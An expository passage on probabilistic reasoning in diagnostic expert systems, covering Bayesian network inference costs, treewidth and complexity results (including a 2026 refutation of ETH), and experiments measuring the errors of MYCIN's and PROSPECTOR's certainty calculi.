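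Simulation saves computing time but still requires someone to specify the joint distribution. Another method he listed, calculating upper and lower bounds, can also reduce the number of judgments the expert has to make. Suppose the expert knows that each of two symptoms occurs in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well, but not how the symptoms are related. At least 60 percent of the sick must have both, since only 20 percent lack each one, and at most 20 percent of the well can have both. With equal numbers of sick and well patients, the probability of disease given both symptoms is at least 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and could be as high as 1. That is enough for a doctor who would treat at 0.7, but not for one who needs 0.9. If the expert adds that no more than 5 percent of the well have both symptoms, the lower bound rises to 0.92, which is enough for both doctors.

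The parallel rule gives 0.92 in all these cases. It provides no margin of error, and more computing time does not change the result, so by Horvitz's standard it is a heuristic. He also classed MYCIN's certainty factors and the early simple Bayes programs as heuristics, because both assume independence throughout. He added that a heuristic can become an approximation once someone works out how it behaves. He noted that it was easy to invent examples where assuming independence went badly wrong, but that nobody had yet determined how much harm the assumption did in many real problems.

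## What does full probabilistic reasoning cost in computation and in expert judgments?

A Bayesian network requires numbers from an expert and computing time to calculate with them. With a suitable kind of table, the expert has to supply only slightly more numbers than a rule base contains. Computing time is the bigger obstacle, because although some networks allow fast calculation, for others nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast.

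### Counting the judgments

Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel, in *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, counted the probabilities needed to specify part of a Bayesian network that diagnoses liver disease. The part has 18 variables: three risk factors, three disorders, and 12 symptoms and test results. If each variable has two values, the full joint distribution requires 2^18 - 1 = 262,143 numbers, while the network needs 43. (The paper gives the first figure as 2^17, or 131,072, about half the correct number.)

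It gets down to 43 by using noisy-OR, a compact way to state how several causes, each able to act alone, produce one effect. Each cause has one number q, the probability that it produces the effect by itself. One more number, the leak probability q₀, covers all the causes that the builder left out. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and noisy-OR assumes that the causes fail independently:

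P(effect absent) = (1 - q₀) × (1 - q₁) × (1 - q₂) × ...

with one factor for the leak and one for each cause that is present.

The burglar alarm in Holmes's network happens to fit this pattern. It stays silent with probability 0.99 if there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake, 0.05 if there is only a burglary, and 0.8 if there is only an earthquake. A burglary by itself therefore fails to set off the alarm with probability 0.05/0.99, or 0.051, and an earthquake by itself fails with probability 0.8/0.99, or 0.808. If both happen, the alarm should stay silent with probability 0.99 × 0.051 × 0.808 = 0.04, and therefore sound with probability 0.96. This is the fourth number in the table, so Holmes didn't need to estimate it. Noisy-OR saves one number out of four here, but for an effect with ten causes it needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

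A noisy-OR network takes one number for each arrow and one for each variable, which is a leak probability if the variable has causes in the network and a prior probability if it doesn't. A rule base with one certainty factor for each link between a disease and a finding needs only the numbers for the links. The difference is small in large systems. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013; first presented in 1993) describes QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of the successor to INTERNIST-1, which had about 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them. That makes about 44,600 numbers, roughly 12 percent more than one per link. Noisy-OR therefore doesn't require the two or more numbers per rule that had made members of the MYCIN team resist a sounder calculus.

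Noisy-OR works only when the effect is a yes/no variable and no cause prevents what another cause produces. For example, a disease that weakens the immune system can keep an infection from causing a fever. Noisy-OR cannot represent this, so the builder has to fill in a larger table for fever, though not for any other variable.

The number of judgments also measures only part of the expert's work. Onísko and Druzdzel built the liver network with a hepatologist in Warsaw. Lucas had earlier worked with a hepatologist in the Netherlands to build a rule-based program for liver disease that used certainty factors. The rule-based program took about 150 hours of meetings over four years, and then considerable time to refine the rules on patient data. Building the network's structure took about 50 hours with experts. But these hours don't show which method needs less of an expert's time, because the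 rule-based program distinguished nearly 80 disorders and the network only 11, and the network's builders calculated all its numbers from patient records instead of asking experts for them.

Onísko and colleagues found that rules and networks require different decisions from experts. For each rule, someone must choose which findings to include, and the quality of the program depends heavily on that choice. For a network, the expert must name the factors that influence a variable, which experts usually do with confidence. But rule writers have more direct control over what the program concludes, while network builders learn the effect of a change mostly by running test cases.

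### Removing variables one at a time

Suppose Holmes has received both phone calls and heard the newscast, and wants to know the probability of a burglary. Eight entries of the joint distribution match what he knows, one for each combination of burglary, earthquake and alarm. A program can avoid calculating all eight by removing the variables that Holmes has neither observed nor asked about, one at a time.

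To remove the earthquake, the program multiplies the tables that mention it and adds the result for "earthquake" to the result for "no earthquake". If there is no burglary and the alarm is sounding, this gives

0.0003 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9997 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.000056

The same calculation for the other combinations gives a new table that no longer mentions the earthquake:

| | Alarm sounding | Alarm silent |
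|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.000449 | 0.000021 |
| No burglary | 0.000056 | 0.000414 |

To remove the alarm, the program multiplies the first column by 0.32 and the second by 0.016, which are the probabilities of both calls in each case, and adds across the rows. The sums are 0.000144 for a burglary and 0.0000245 for no burglary. The program then multiplies these by the prior probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.9999, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a burglary is 6 in 10,000, as before.

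Removing variables one at a time saves little work when the joint distribution has eight entries, but the savings grow quickly with the number of variables. Suppose thirty yes/no variables form a chain in which each influences only the next. Their joint distribution has more than a billion entries, but if the program starts at the top of the chain, each removal takes only four multiplications and two additions, so it reaches the last variable after 116 multiplications.

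The amount of computation depends on the order in which the program removes variables. For example, a doctor might ask for the probability of one of a disease's twenty possible symptoms, which are independent given the disease. If the program removes the other symptoms first, it never handles more than two variables together. If it removes the disease first, it has to create a table for all twenty symptoms, with over a million entries.

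### Trees, loops and treewidth

The treewidth of a network measures how large these tables have to become. It is one less than the largest number of variables the program has to handle together when it removes variables in the best possible order. The chain has a treewidth of 1, and Holmes's network has a treewidth of 2 because removing the earthquake involves the earthquake, the burglary and the alarm. For yes/no variables, the largest calculation in a network of treewidth k covers 2^(k+1) combinations, so the total time grows in proportion to the size of the network but doubles with each unit of treewidth.

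Treewidth can also be defined from the network's graph alone, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag do in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The first step is to link every pair of variables that share an effect and ignore the direction of the arrows. The next is to add links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another, when the added links are chosen to make that group as small as possible.

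Pearl's algorithm of the 1980s works on networks without loops. The program passes a short table along each link, towards one end of the network and then back, which gives it the probability of every variable. For networks with loops, Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published the standard solution in 1988. Their method groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passes tables between the clusters. Most later software uses this junction-tree method or a variant of it. Its computing time depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. With the best grouping, that cluster has one more variable than the network's treewidth.

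A large network can therefore require less computation than a much smaller one. As Kwisthout and colleagues note, builders try to keep treewidth low by limiting the number of causes each variable has, since the causes of one effect always end up in the same cluster. Noisy-OR also helps keep treewidth low. Heckerman and Shwe describe a finding with many causes as a sequence of steps, in which each disease in turn has a chance to produce the finding if no earlier one has. Each step involves only three variables, however many diseases there are.

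But this doesn't remove the loops that form when many diseases share many findings. Loops accumulate quickly in randomly linked networks. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) starts from the result that the treewidth of such a network is almost always proportional to its size once the number of links exceeds a certain multiple of the number of variables. Medical networks are not random, but one with 40,000 links between 600 diseases and 4,000 findings is heavily connected.

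### Quickscore

Heckerman's 1989 Quickscore algorithm avoids these clusters in medical networks where independent diseases cause findings through noisy-OR. It exploits the fact that absent findings are much easier to handle than present ones.

If a finding is absent, every disease the patient has must have failed to cause it. The noisy-OR formula gives the probability of this as a product with a separate factor for each disease, so the program can adjust each disease on its own. If a finding is present, at least one disease caused it but the program doesn't know which, and the probability doesn't separate. Quickscore therefore rewrites presence in terms of absence. For two findings,

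P(both present) = 1 - P(first absent) - P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Suppose two independent diseases each affect 10 percent of patients, and each causes each finding with probability 0.8. A disease fails to produce a particular finding with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the finding is absent with probability 0.92², or 0.846. Both findings are absent with probability (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2²)² = 0.904², or 0.817. The probability that both are present is therefore 1 - 0.846 - 0.846 + 0.817, or about 0.124. The same calculation for patients who have the first disease gives 0.668, so a patient with both findings has that disease with probability 0.1 × 0.668/0.124, or 54 percent.

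The formula has 2^m terms for m present findings, so three findings require eight terms. Absent findings add almost nothing to the time. Heckerman and Shwe considered Quickscore efficient for up to 15 present findings, or 32,768 terms. Their test cases were 20 difficult hospital cases with 18 to 51 present findings. Compared with a case with 15, the one with 18 takes eight times as long and one with 51 takes about 69 billion times as long.

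Faster computers have raised this limit but not removed it. At ten billion multiplications a second, a program that needed one multiplication per disease for each term could handle 30 present findings and 600 diseases in about a minute. That would cover six of the 20 cases. A case with 51 findings would still take about four years.

### Sampling with weights

Heckerman and Shwe used sampling for those cases. Plain simulation discards most of its samples when the observations are improbable. In Holmes's network, the newscast and both calls occur together on about one day in 41,000, so a program would discard nearly every day it simulated.

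Likelihood weighting keeps every sample. The program sets the observed variables to their observed values and draws values only for the rest. It then weights each sample by the probability of the observations given the drawn values of their causes. A simulated day with an earthquake and an alarm has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. A day with neither has a weight of 0.0002 × 0.4 × 0.04, or about 3 in a million. The estimated probability of a burglary is the total weight of the days with a burglary divided by the total weight of all the days.

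Rare causes still create a problem. More than half of the correct probability of a burglary comes from days with both a burglary and an earthquake, because only an earthquake makes the newscast likely. Such a day comes up about three times in 100 million draws. A program that drew 100,000 days would probably draw none of these, and would typically put the probability of a burglary at 2 or 3 in 10,000 instead of 6. Nothing in the output would reveal the error. One remedy is to draw rare causes more often than they occur and reduce their weights to compensate.

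Heckerman and Shwe combined likelihood weighting with this remedy and another refinement, and drew 70,000 to 100,000 samples per case, which took up to three hours on a desktop computer of the time. Simple Bayes and a model equivalent to MYCIN's parallel rule each took less than a second. On cases like these, the defenders of simple formulas were right that a fuller probabilistic model was much slower, but the formulas were not much faster than simple Bayes.

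### What the hardness theorems prove

No known exact method is fast on every Bayesian network, and there is strong reason to think none exists. Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof relates these networks to 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether a set of yes/no variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables.

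Such a list is easy to turn into a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin, each condition becomes an effect of the coins for its variables, and one last variable is true when all the conditions hold. The probability of that last variable being true is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. A program that calculated probabilities quickly in every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP, a class that includes thousands of practical problems. So exact inference is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the network) on all networks unless P = NP. This confirms Schocken's suspicion about dependent findings, but only for networks in general.

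Inference is probably harder than 3-SAT, because the probability also shows how many assignments satisfy the formula. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives an example with three switches, where switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings meet both conditions, so the last variable in the corresponding network has a probability of 5/8. Computer scientists classify exact inference with such counting problems. The yes/no version of inference is complete for a class called PP (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009, *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*), and PP contains all of NP.

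In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too. For absolute error, they showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probability of a variable given some observations to within a fixed error below 0.5 on every network. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error than that program does.

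Suppose a program could make such estimates quickly. We could use it to solve a 3-SAT problem by giving it the problem's network, telling it that all the conditions hold, and asking for the probability that the first coin landed heads. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some working assignment includes heads. Otherwise, some working assignment includes tails. We add that value to the observations and repeat for each remaining coin. If the final assignment doesn't meet all the conditions, no assignment does.

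The difficulty comes from the observations. Without any, simulating 10,000 patients is enough to estimate the probability of a disease to within about 1 percentage point 95 percent of the time, whatever the network's size. Sampling can fail as it did for Holmes when the observations rarely occur together.

Both theorems concern the worst case. For any algorithm there are networks on which it is slow, but those may not resemble medical networks. The networks in the proofs come from logic puzzles, and most of their tables contain only zeros and ones. The theorems also describe only how time grows as networks grow, whereas a hospital needs answers from one particular network of a fixed size. NP-hardness therefore doesn't justify giving up coherence for a particular diagnostic problem, and the builder has to find out whether that problem is hard.

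### Is small treewidth necessary?

Low treewidth is enough to make inference fast. Researchers also asked whether another structural feature could make it fast in some class of heavily looped networks.

In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag concluded that inference in Bayesian networks needs small treewidth to be efficient, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps on some inputs. Dániel Marx had used ETH to prove a limit on constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable one of many possible values so that every constraint on a pair of variables holds. He showed that on any class of these problems with unlimited treewidth k, the running time must include the problem's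 size raised to a power that grows almost in proportion to k. Kwisthout and colleagues showed how to turn each such problem into a Bayesian network with nearly the same treewidth, so a similar limit applies to inference.

ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is about

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C, which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation that one of the company's Claude models found independently, and by late November there was also a simpler one, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes. What Kwisthout and colleagues proved is still valid as an implication: if inference were fast on networks of large treewidth, ETH would fail. But ETH has failed anyway, so the implication no longer gives any reason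 to think that inference is slow.

#ETH, the counting version of ETH, is also false. It asserts that counting the working assignments of a 3-SAT problem takes exponential time, and both companies' algorithms count those assignments. So #ETH can't replace ETH here, even though exact inference amounts to counting.

A weaker counting hypothesis has not been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller fixed power of n, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms divide the exponent by roughly the square root of log n, a far smaller saving, so they are consistent with SH and its counting version, #SH. Brunner and colleagues also proved that hardness arguments based on ETH usually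 work with SH, though with slightly weaker conclusions.

Their method applies directly to the network of coins and conditions, whose size is proportional to that of the 3-SAT problem. If #SH is true, no algorithm for exact inference in networks of yes/no variables can reduce the 2^k in the junction-tree method's running time to something like 2^(k^0.99). This supports the view that treewidth is a real obstacle, although the result applies to networks in general and not to every class of them. Brunner and colleagues do not recover Marx's theorem. SH seems too weak to restore it in full, because Marx's argument turns a fast algorithm for constraint satisfaction into one for 3-SAT that saves less than a fixed power.

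Another assumption covers variables with many values. It concerns Clique, the problem of finding k points in a graph of n points that are all linked to each other. The assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm solves Clique in time F(k) × n^c, where F can be any computable function but c must be the same for all k. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) used it to recover many earlier results about treewidth, though not the one about Bayesian networks.

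Clique is easy to express as a network in which each of k variables picks one of the graph's n points, and each pair of variables has a yes/no effect that is true if their points are linked. All these effects can be true together only if the graph contains k points that are all linked to each other. The method of Kwisthout and colleagues then gives a single variable to ask about and keeps the treewidth close to k. So if FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent on network size in the running time cannot stay fixed as treewidth grows. Under ETH, the exponent had to grow almost in proportion to treewidth, but this argument doesn't show how fast it must grow and leaves open slower rates, such as the square root of treewidth. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, had already classified inference without ETH, using a probabilistic relative of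 W[1].

The result that best answers the original question does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) considered the easiest graphs of each treewidth, with only yes/no variables. It proved that even on those graphs, some choice of numbers makes inference take longer than any fixed power of the treewidth. The main proof assumed that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly even by a separate program tailored to each input size, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. It also assumed that every graph of large treewidth contains a fairly large square grid, in the sense that deleting and merging parts of the graph leaves one. This second assumption has since been proved, as *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) records. The 2012 paper also gave sharper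 versions of the result that used ETH, and those are no longer supported.

Their conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because treewidth can grow slowly without making inference impractical. If the treewidth k is only about the logarithm of the number of variables, then 2^k is no larger than the network itself, and the junction-tree method is still fast for yes/no variables.

Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's depend only on P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect them. Kwisthout and colleagues had noted that a 3-SAT algorithm could be fast enough to refute ETH and still not run in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require a much faster method for 3-SAT than OpenAI's. He also points out that the consequences people drew from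 ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

### What programs can do now

The new algorithms don't make any real network easier. Dias and Lima worked out the constants hidden in OpenAI's proof and found that, for problems with a limited number of conditions per variable, its guarantee is no better than trying every assignment until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

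Practical programs for exact counting work differently, and Dias and Lima name sharpSAT and d4 as the standard in October 2026. These programs fix the value of one variable and check whether the remaining conditions fall into groups with no variables in common. They count each group separately, multiply the counts, and store each group's count in case the group comes up again. In the example with three switches, turning switch 2 on satisfies both conditions and leaves four settings of the other two. Turning it off leaves two separate conditions, that switch 1 is on and that switch 3 is on, with one setting each. The total is 4 + 1 × 1 = 5.

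The same process works for a Bayesian network if each assignment is weighted by its probability. It can succeed where treewidth alone suggests it should fail, because fixing one variable often determines others when a table contains zeros and ones. It helps less when the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, as most do in Holmes's network.

Memory limits the junction-tree method. With yes/no variables and a treewidth of 30, the largest table has 2^31 entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, which a modern workstation can hold. A treewidth of 40 would require about 18 terabytes, so a thousand times as much memory allows only about ten more units of treewidth.

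## How large are the errors in simulated problems?

When a diagnostic program is wrong about a real patient, the error may come from its calculus or from the numbers the expert supplied. Simulation separates the two. The experimenter makes up a joint distribution for a few variables, uses it to work out the numbers a perfect expert would give, and feeds those numbers to the program. The same distribution gives the correct answers, so any error in the program's answers comes from the calculus.

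Ben Wise and Max Henrion of Carnegie Mellon University proposed this kind of comparison in the mid-1980s. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1986), they reported that many researchers believed the choice of calculus hardly affected a system's conclusions, but nobody seemed to have tested this. Wise and a group at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas tested it over the next few years.

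### A correct answer for uncertain evidence

*Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 1986) compares certainty factors with probabilities by using the 1975 definition to convert one into the other. If a proposition has a prior probability of 0.5, a certainty factor of +0.8 raises the probability to 0.9 and one of -0.8 lowers it to 0.1.

When the evidence is certain, ordinary conditioning on the joint distribution gives the correct answer. But a rule's condition is often only probable, which makes the correct answer less obvious. Wise's standard was minimum cross-entropy, which picks the joint distribution closest to the old one among all those that agree with the new probabilities. Cross-entropy measures how much information it would take to change one distribution into the other.

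Suppose that A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and that the probability that both are true is 0.111. They are negatively correlated, since that probability would be 0.25 if they were independent. New evidence raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1. The program multiplies the entries where A is true by one factor and the rest by another, so that A's total becomes 0.9. It then does the same for B, which changes A's total, so it alternates between them until both totals are right. The probability that both are true falls from 0.111 to 0.055.

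Wise defended this standard mainly with a 1980 theorem by J. E. Shore and R. W. Johnson. They proved that any method that meets four consistency conditions must give the same answers as minimum cross-entropy. One condition is that restating the information in an equivalent form must not change the answer.

### The error in "and"

MYCIN gives "A and B" the smaller of the two certainty factors. Wise compared this rule with the standard for two pairs of propositions, the negatively correlated pair above and a positively correlated pair in which both propositions are true in 39 percent of cases.

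| CFs of A and B | MYCIN's CF for "A and B" | Standard, negative correlation | Standard, positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 and +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.776 | +0.746 |
| +0.8 and -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.501 | -0.746 |
| -0.8 and -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.991 | -0.885 |

With negative correlation and two favourable certainty factors, MYCIN's answer corresponds to a probability of 0.82, negligibly different from the correct 0.80. With one favourable and one unfavourable factor, it gives 0.022 instead of 0.055, and with two unfavourable factors it gives 0.022 instead of 0.001.

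Wise traced these errors to MYCIN's use of the minimum, which takes account of only one of the two certainty factors. When the evidence conflicts, MYCIN ignores the favourable part, and when both parts are unfavourable, it ignores one of them. The errors can be much larger than those in the table. Suppose that 95 percent of a hospital's patients are adults, that 1 percent have a certain infection, and that the two are independent. A test then proves that a patient has the infection, but there is no evidence about the patient's age. The probability that the patient is an adult with the infection should rise from about 1 percent to 95 percent. MYCIN instead takes the minimum of the certainty factors, which are 0 for "adult" and 1 for "infection", and leaves the probability at about 1 percent.

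The figures in the table depend on how one reads the certainty factors. Wise took +0.8 to mean that A has a probability of 0.9 given all the evidence. But MYCIN calculated its belief in A only from the rules about A, so it may be more natural to take +0.8 as the effect of one observation on its own. An observation that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose there is one such observation for A and another for B, with independent errors. If A and B are negatively correlated, the probability of "A and B" by Bayes' theorem is then 0.56, which is a certainty factor of 0.50. MYCIN's value of 0.8 is almost exactly right on Wise's reading but far too high on this one. If the observation about B is unfavourable instead, the correct certainty factor is -0.73, and MYCIN's -0.8 is nearly right.

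So cross-entropy is not a neutral standard when a program has uncertain evidence about several correlated propositions. The two readings agree if the evidence is certain, if it concerns only one proposition, or if the propositions were independent to begin with, so this doesn't affect the example of the infected adult.

Wise's results show how the formulas behave with numbers converted to fit the 1975 definition, but Heckerman noted that MYCIN's experts had instead given rough estimates of P(h | e).

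### Too weak or too strong?

Wise fitted a straight line to Shortliffe's published comparison of MYCIN's certainty factors with correct values, and found that MYCIN's response to evidence was only about 51 percent of the correct amount. The line accounted for 74 percent of the variation. Wise conjectured that the rules for "and", "or" and chains caused the shortfall by discarding evidence, and that the parallel rule partly made up for it by overstating. But the parallel rule can also understate, as it does for two symptoms that are independent within each group, so we can't tell from the regression which formula was responsible.

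MYCIN's formulas can also respond too strongly to evidence. They did so when Wise and Henrion tested them on a published set of nine rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents, plus two rules of their own. Wise and Henrion ran only four tests on this one rule set and called the results primarily illustrative, but the direction of the error evidently depends on the rules.

To find out which kinds of rules cause errors, Wise built 36 small rule sets, with up to 12 rules each, and ran each one on 16 to 256 combinations of inputs. Where the rules did not determine the whole joint distribution, Wise filled in the rest by maximum entropy, which adds as little information as possible beyond the rules. A calculus scored 1 if it was always right, 0 if its squared error was equal to that of random guessing, and -1 if it was as wrong as possible. When the prior and the correct probability are both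 one half, a score of 0.998 means a typical error of about 1 percentage point, and 0.517 means about 20 points.

These were MYCIN's best and worst scores among the results Wise published. Wise's summary also mentions situations where MYCIN did worse than random guessing, but these must have been individual inputs, since no published average for a rule set was that low. MYCIN scored 0.99 or more on several rule sets with negatively correlated conditions, where the conclusion did not have to become unlikely when the conditions were false. It did worse when a false condition should have lowered belief in the conclusion, because the serial rule leaves that belief unchanged.

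The worst score came from a rule set in which two rules support one conclusion and the evidence is conditionally independent, which should suit the parallel rule. Wise also tested a modified MYCIN that differs only in letting unfavourable evidence pass through a rule, and it scored 0.997 on the same rule set. Nearly all of the error therefore came from the serial rule rather than the parallel rule.

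However, correcting the serial rule made other results worse. The modified version's lowest score was 0.011, little better than guessing, and its four worst rule sets were among the original's best. When a rule has three conditions and the evidence is mixed, "and" discards two of the three certainty factors and often overstates the case against the rule's condition. The original MYCIN then leaves belief in the conclusion unchanged, so its serial-rule error offsets the error from "and", while the modified version lowers that belief too far.

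A simplified probability model that assumed conditional independence had the best worst-case score, 0.643. Three other methods, including PROSPECTOR, did worse than random guessing on at least one rule set.

### PROSPECTOR on random networks

Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (1986), of the McDonnell Douglas group, tested PROSPECTOR on a larger scale in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*. They generated 800 random networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They calculated the correct answers by minimum cross-entropy, using the program described in *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 1985).

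Many of the networks made little sense. In some, one piece of evidence supported the conclusion but both together counted against it, and PROSPECTOR's error was often more than 0.5. The group kept only the 139 networks where the conclusion was most likely with both pieces of evidence and least likely with neither, or the other way round. They gave each piece of evidence five new probabilities in turn, from 0 to 1, which made 25 combinations per network and 3,475 test cases in all. For each network, they used whichever of PROSPECTOR's formulas ("and", "or" or independent evidence) worked best.

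| Evidence in the network | Number of networks | Average error | Average of each network's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Dependent | 73 | 0.022 | 0.083 |

An average error of 1 or 2 percentage points would rarely matter to a geologist. But the errors grew with the strength of the evidence, and Yadrick and colleagues noted that a real system would most need to handle strong evidence well. In their example, which resembles parts of PROSPECTOR's mineral networks, the conclusion has a prior probability of 5 percent. Two independent pieces of evidence, with priors of 1 and 2 percent, raise it to 60 and 70 percent separately and to 95 percent together.

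If both pieces of evidence are certain to be present, PROSPECTOR's formula for independent evidence gives 98.5 percent, close to the correct 95 percent. If the user instead thinks each piece is 50 percent likely to be present, the four combinations of present and absent are equally likely. The conclusion has probabilities of 95, 59, 70 and 3 percent in them, so the correct answer is the average, 57 percent. PROSPECTOR gives 84 percent because it calculates how far each uncertain piece would raise the conclusion alone, from 5 percent to 32 or 37 percent, and then multiplies these large increases in the odds. The choice of standard makes no difference here because the two pieces of evidence were already independent.

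This example also shows why random networks are a poor guide to medicine. In a typical random network the conclusion is true about half the time, whereas most diseases are rare and some findings are strong evidence for them. This difference makes random networks too easy a test, but perverse interactions make some of them too hard, and only about one in six networks survived the group's filter. The averages in the table are therefore best read as errors for moderate evidence about common conclusions.

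### Tuning the numbers

Builders of expert systems adjusted their numbers until the system gave good answers on test cases, rather than simply accepting the values a definition implied. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987) asked how accurate a calculus could be after the best possible adjustment. This approach also avoids the dispute over how to convert certainty factors, since the adjusted numbers don't have to fit any definition.

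They drew 109 networks at random, again with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. For each network and each method, a search program found the numbers that minimised the squared error over 25 combinations of evidence. Besides MYCIN's parallel rule and PROSPECTOR, they tested a linear equation, which adds a fixed amount for each piece of evidence, and an independence model. The independence model stores the probability of the conclusion for each of the four combinations of evidence, and averages them as if the two pieces were independent in the whole population. (Simple Bayes instead assumes independence given the disease.)

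| Method | Numbers to set | Average error after tuning | Largest error for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, so an error of 0.048 is about 5 percentage points. The independence model's error was lower by 0.041. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did no better than the linear equation and performed poorly on the same networks.

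Wise and colleagues found that these three methods fail when the effects of the evidence are not additive. Suppose a machine breaks down 10 percent of the time when its temperature and pressure are normal, 20 percent when one of them is high, and 90 percent when both are. Each high reading alone adds 10 points, so a linear equation predicts 30 percent for both, which is 60 points too low. Tuned MYCIN's error was about 0.12 times this gap (0.60 here) plus 0.001, or 0.07 for the machine. By the same formula, the gap in the random networks must have averaged about 38 points. Medical findings may interact less, in which case the tuned formulas would do better.

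The independence model's advantage is also less impressive than it looks, because with two pieces of evidence, its four numbers are the correct answers for every case in which the evidence is certain. Ten pieces of evidence would require 1,024 numbers, unless the builder found combinations that could safely be left out.

Random networks violate PROSPECTOR's assumptions, so *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance* (Wise, 1987) repeated the comparison on networks that satisfied them exactly. On a scale where the linear equation scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1, PROSPECTOR improved from 0.07 to 0.52, but the independence model still did better, with 0.90. PROSPECTOR's formula is exact on such networks when the evidence is certain, so its errors came from interpolating when the evidence was uncertain. Both pieces of evidence were nearly certain in only 4 of the 25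 test combinations, so a doctor who usually knows whether a patient has a fever would see much less of this error.

Tuning reduces the average error, but when a formula cannot represent a dependence, tuning improves some answers and makes others worse. For the three news reports copied from one interview, lowering each report's certainty factor from 0.65 to 0.37 makes the parallel rule give the correct 0.75 for all three together, instead of 0.96. But if only one report appears, the probability of the deaths then rises from 10 to 15 percent when it should rise to 24.

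The search program also had the correct answer for every combination of evidence, an advantage no builder has. A builder with all those answers could store them in a table and wouldn't need a calculus.

### When people choose the numbers

The McDonnell Douglas group then asked whether people could tune such systems themselves. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, recruited 60 of the company's employees. The employees first learned to diagnose the imaginary machine described above, which had breakdown rates of 10, 20 and 90 percent. They guessed from its temperature and pressure and then saw the right answer, until they were correct about 85 percent of the time.

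The researchers then randomly assigned ten people to each of six calculi and had them build a system, test it and adjust it until they were satisfied. One calculus came from EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without its medical knowledge. Two others were fuzzy set theory, which treats membership in vague categories such as "high" as a matter of degree, and Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave part of a belief uncommitted. Each system then diagnosed 30 new cases.

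| Calculus | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

When only one reading is high, always answering "working" is right 80 percent of the time. The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were right less than half the time on these cases, although their builders had been no more likely than anyone else to misjudge such cases during training. Cases with conflicting readings made up 30 percent of the problems, so overall accuracy was about 72 percent for EMYCIN, 67 percent for PROSPECTOR and 83 percent for the independence model. With ten people per group, the overall differences between the calculi were not statistically significant, but the differences in their performance across types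 of case were.

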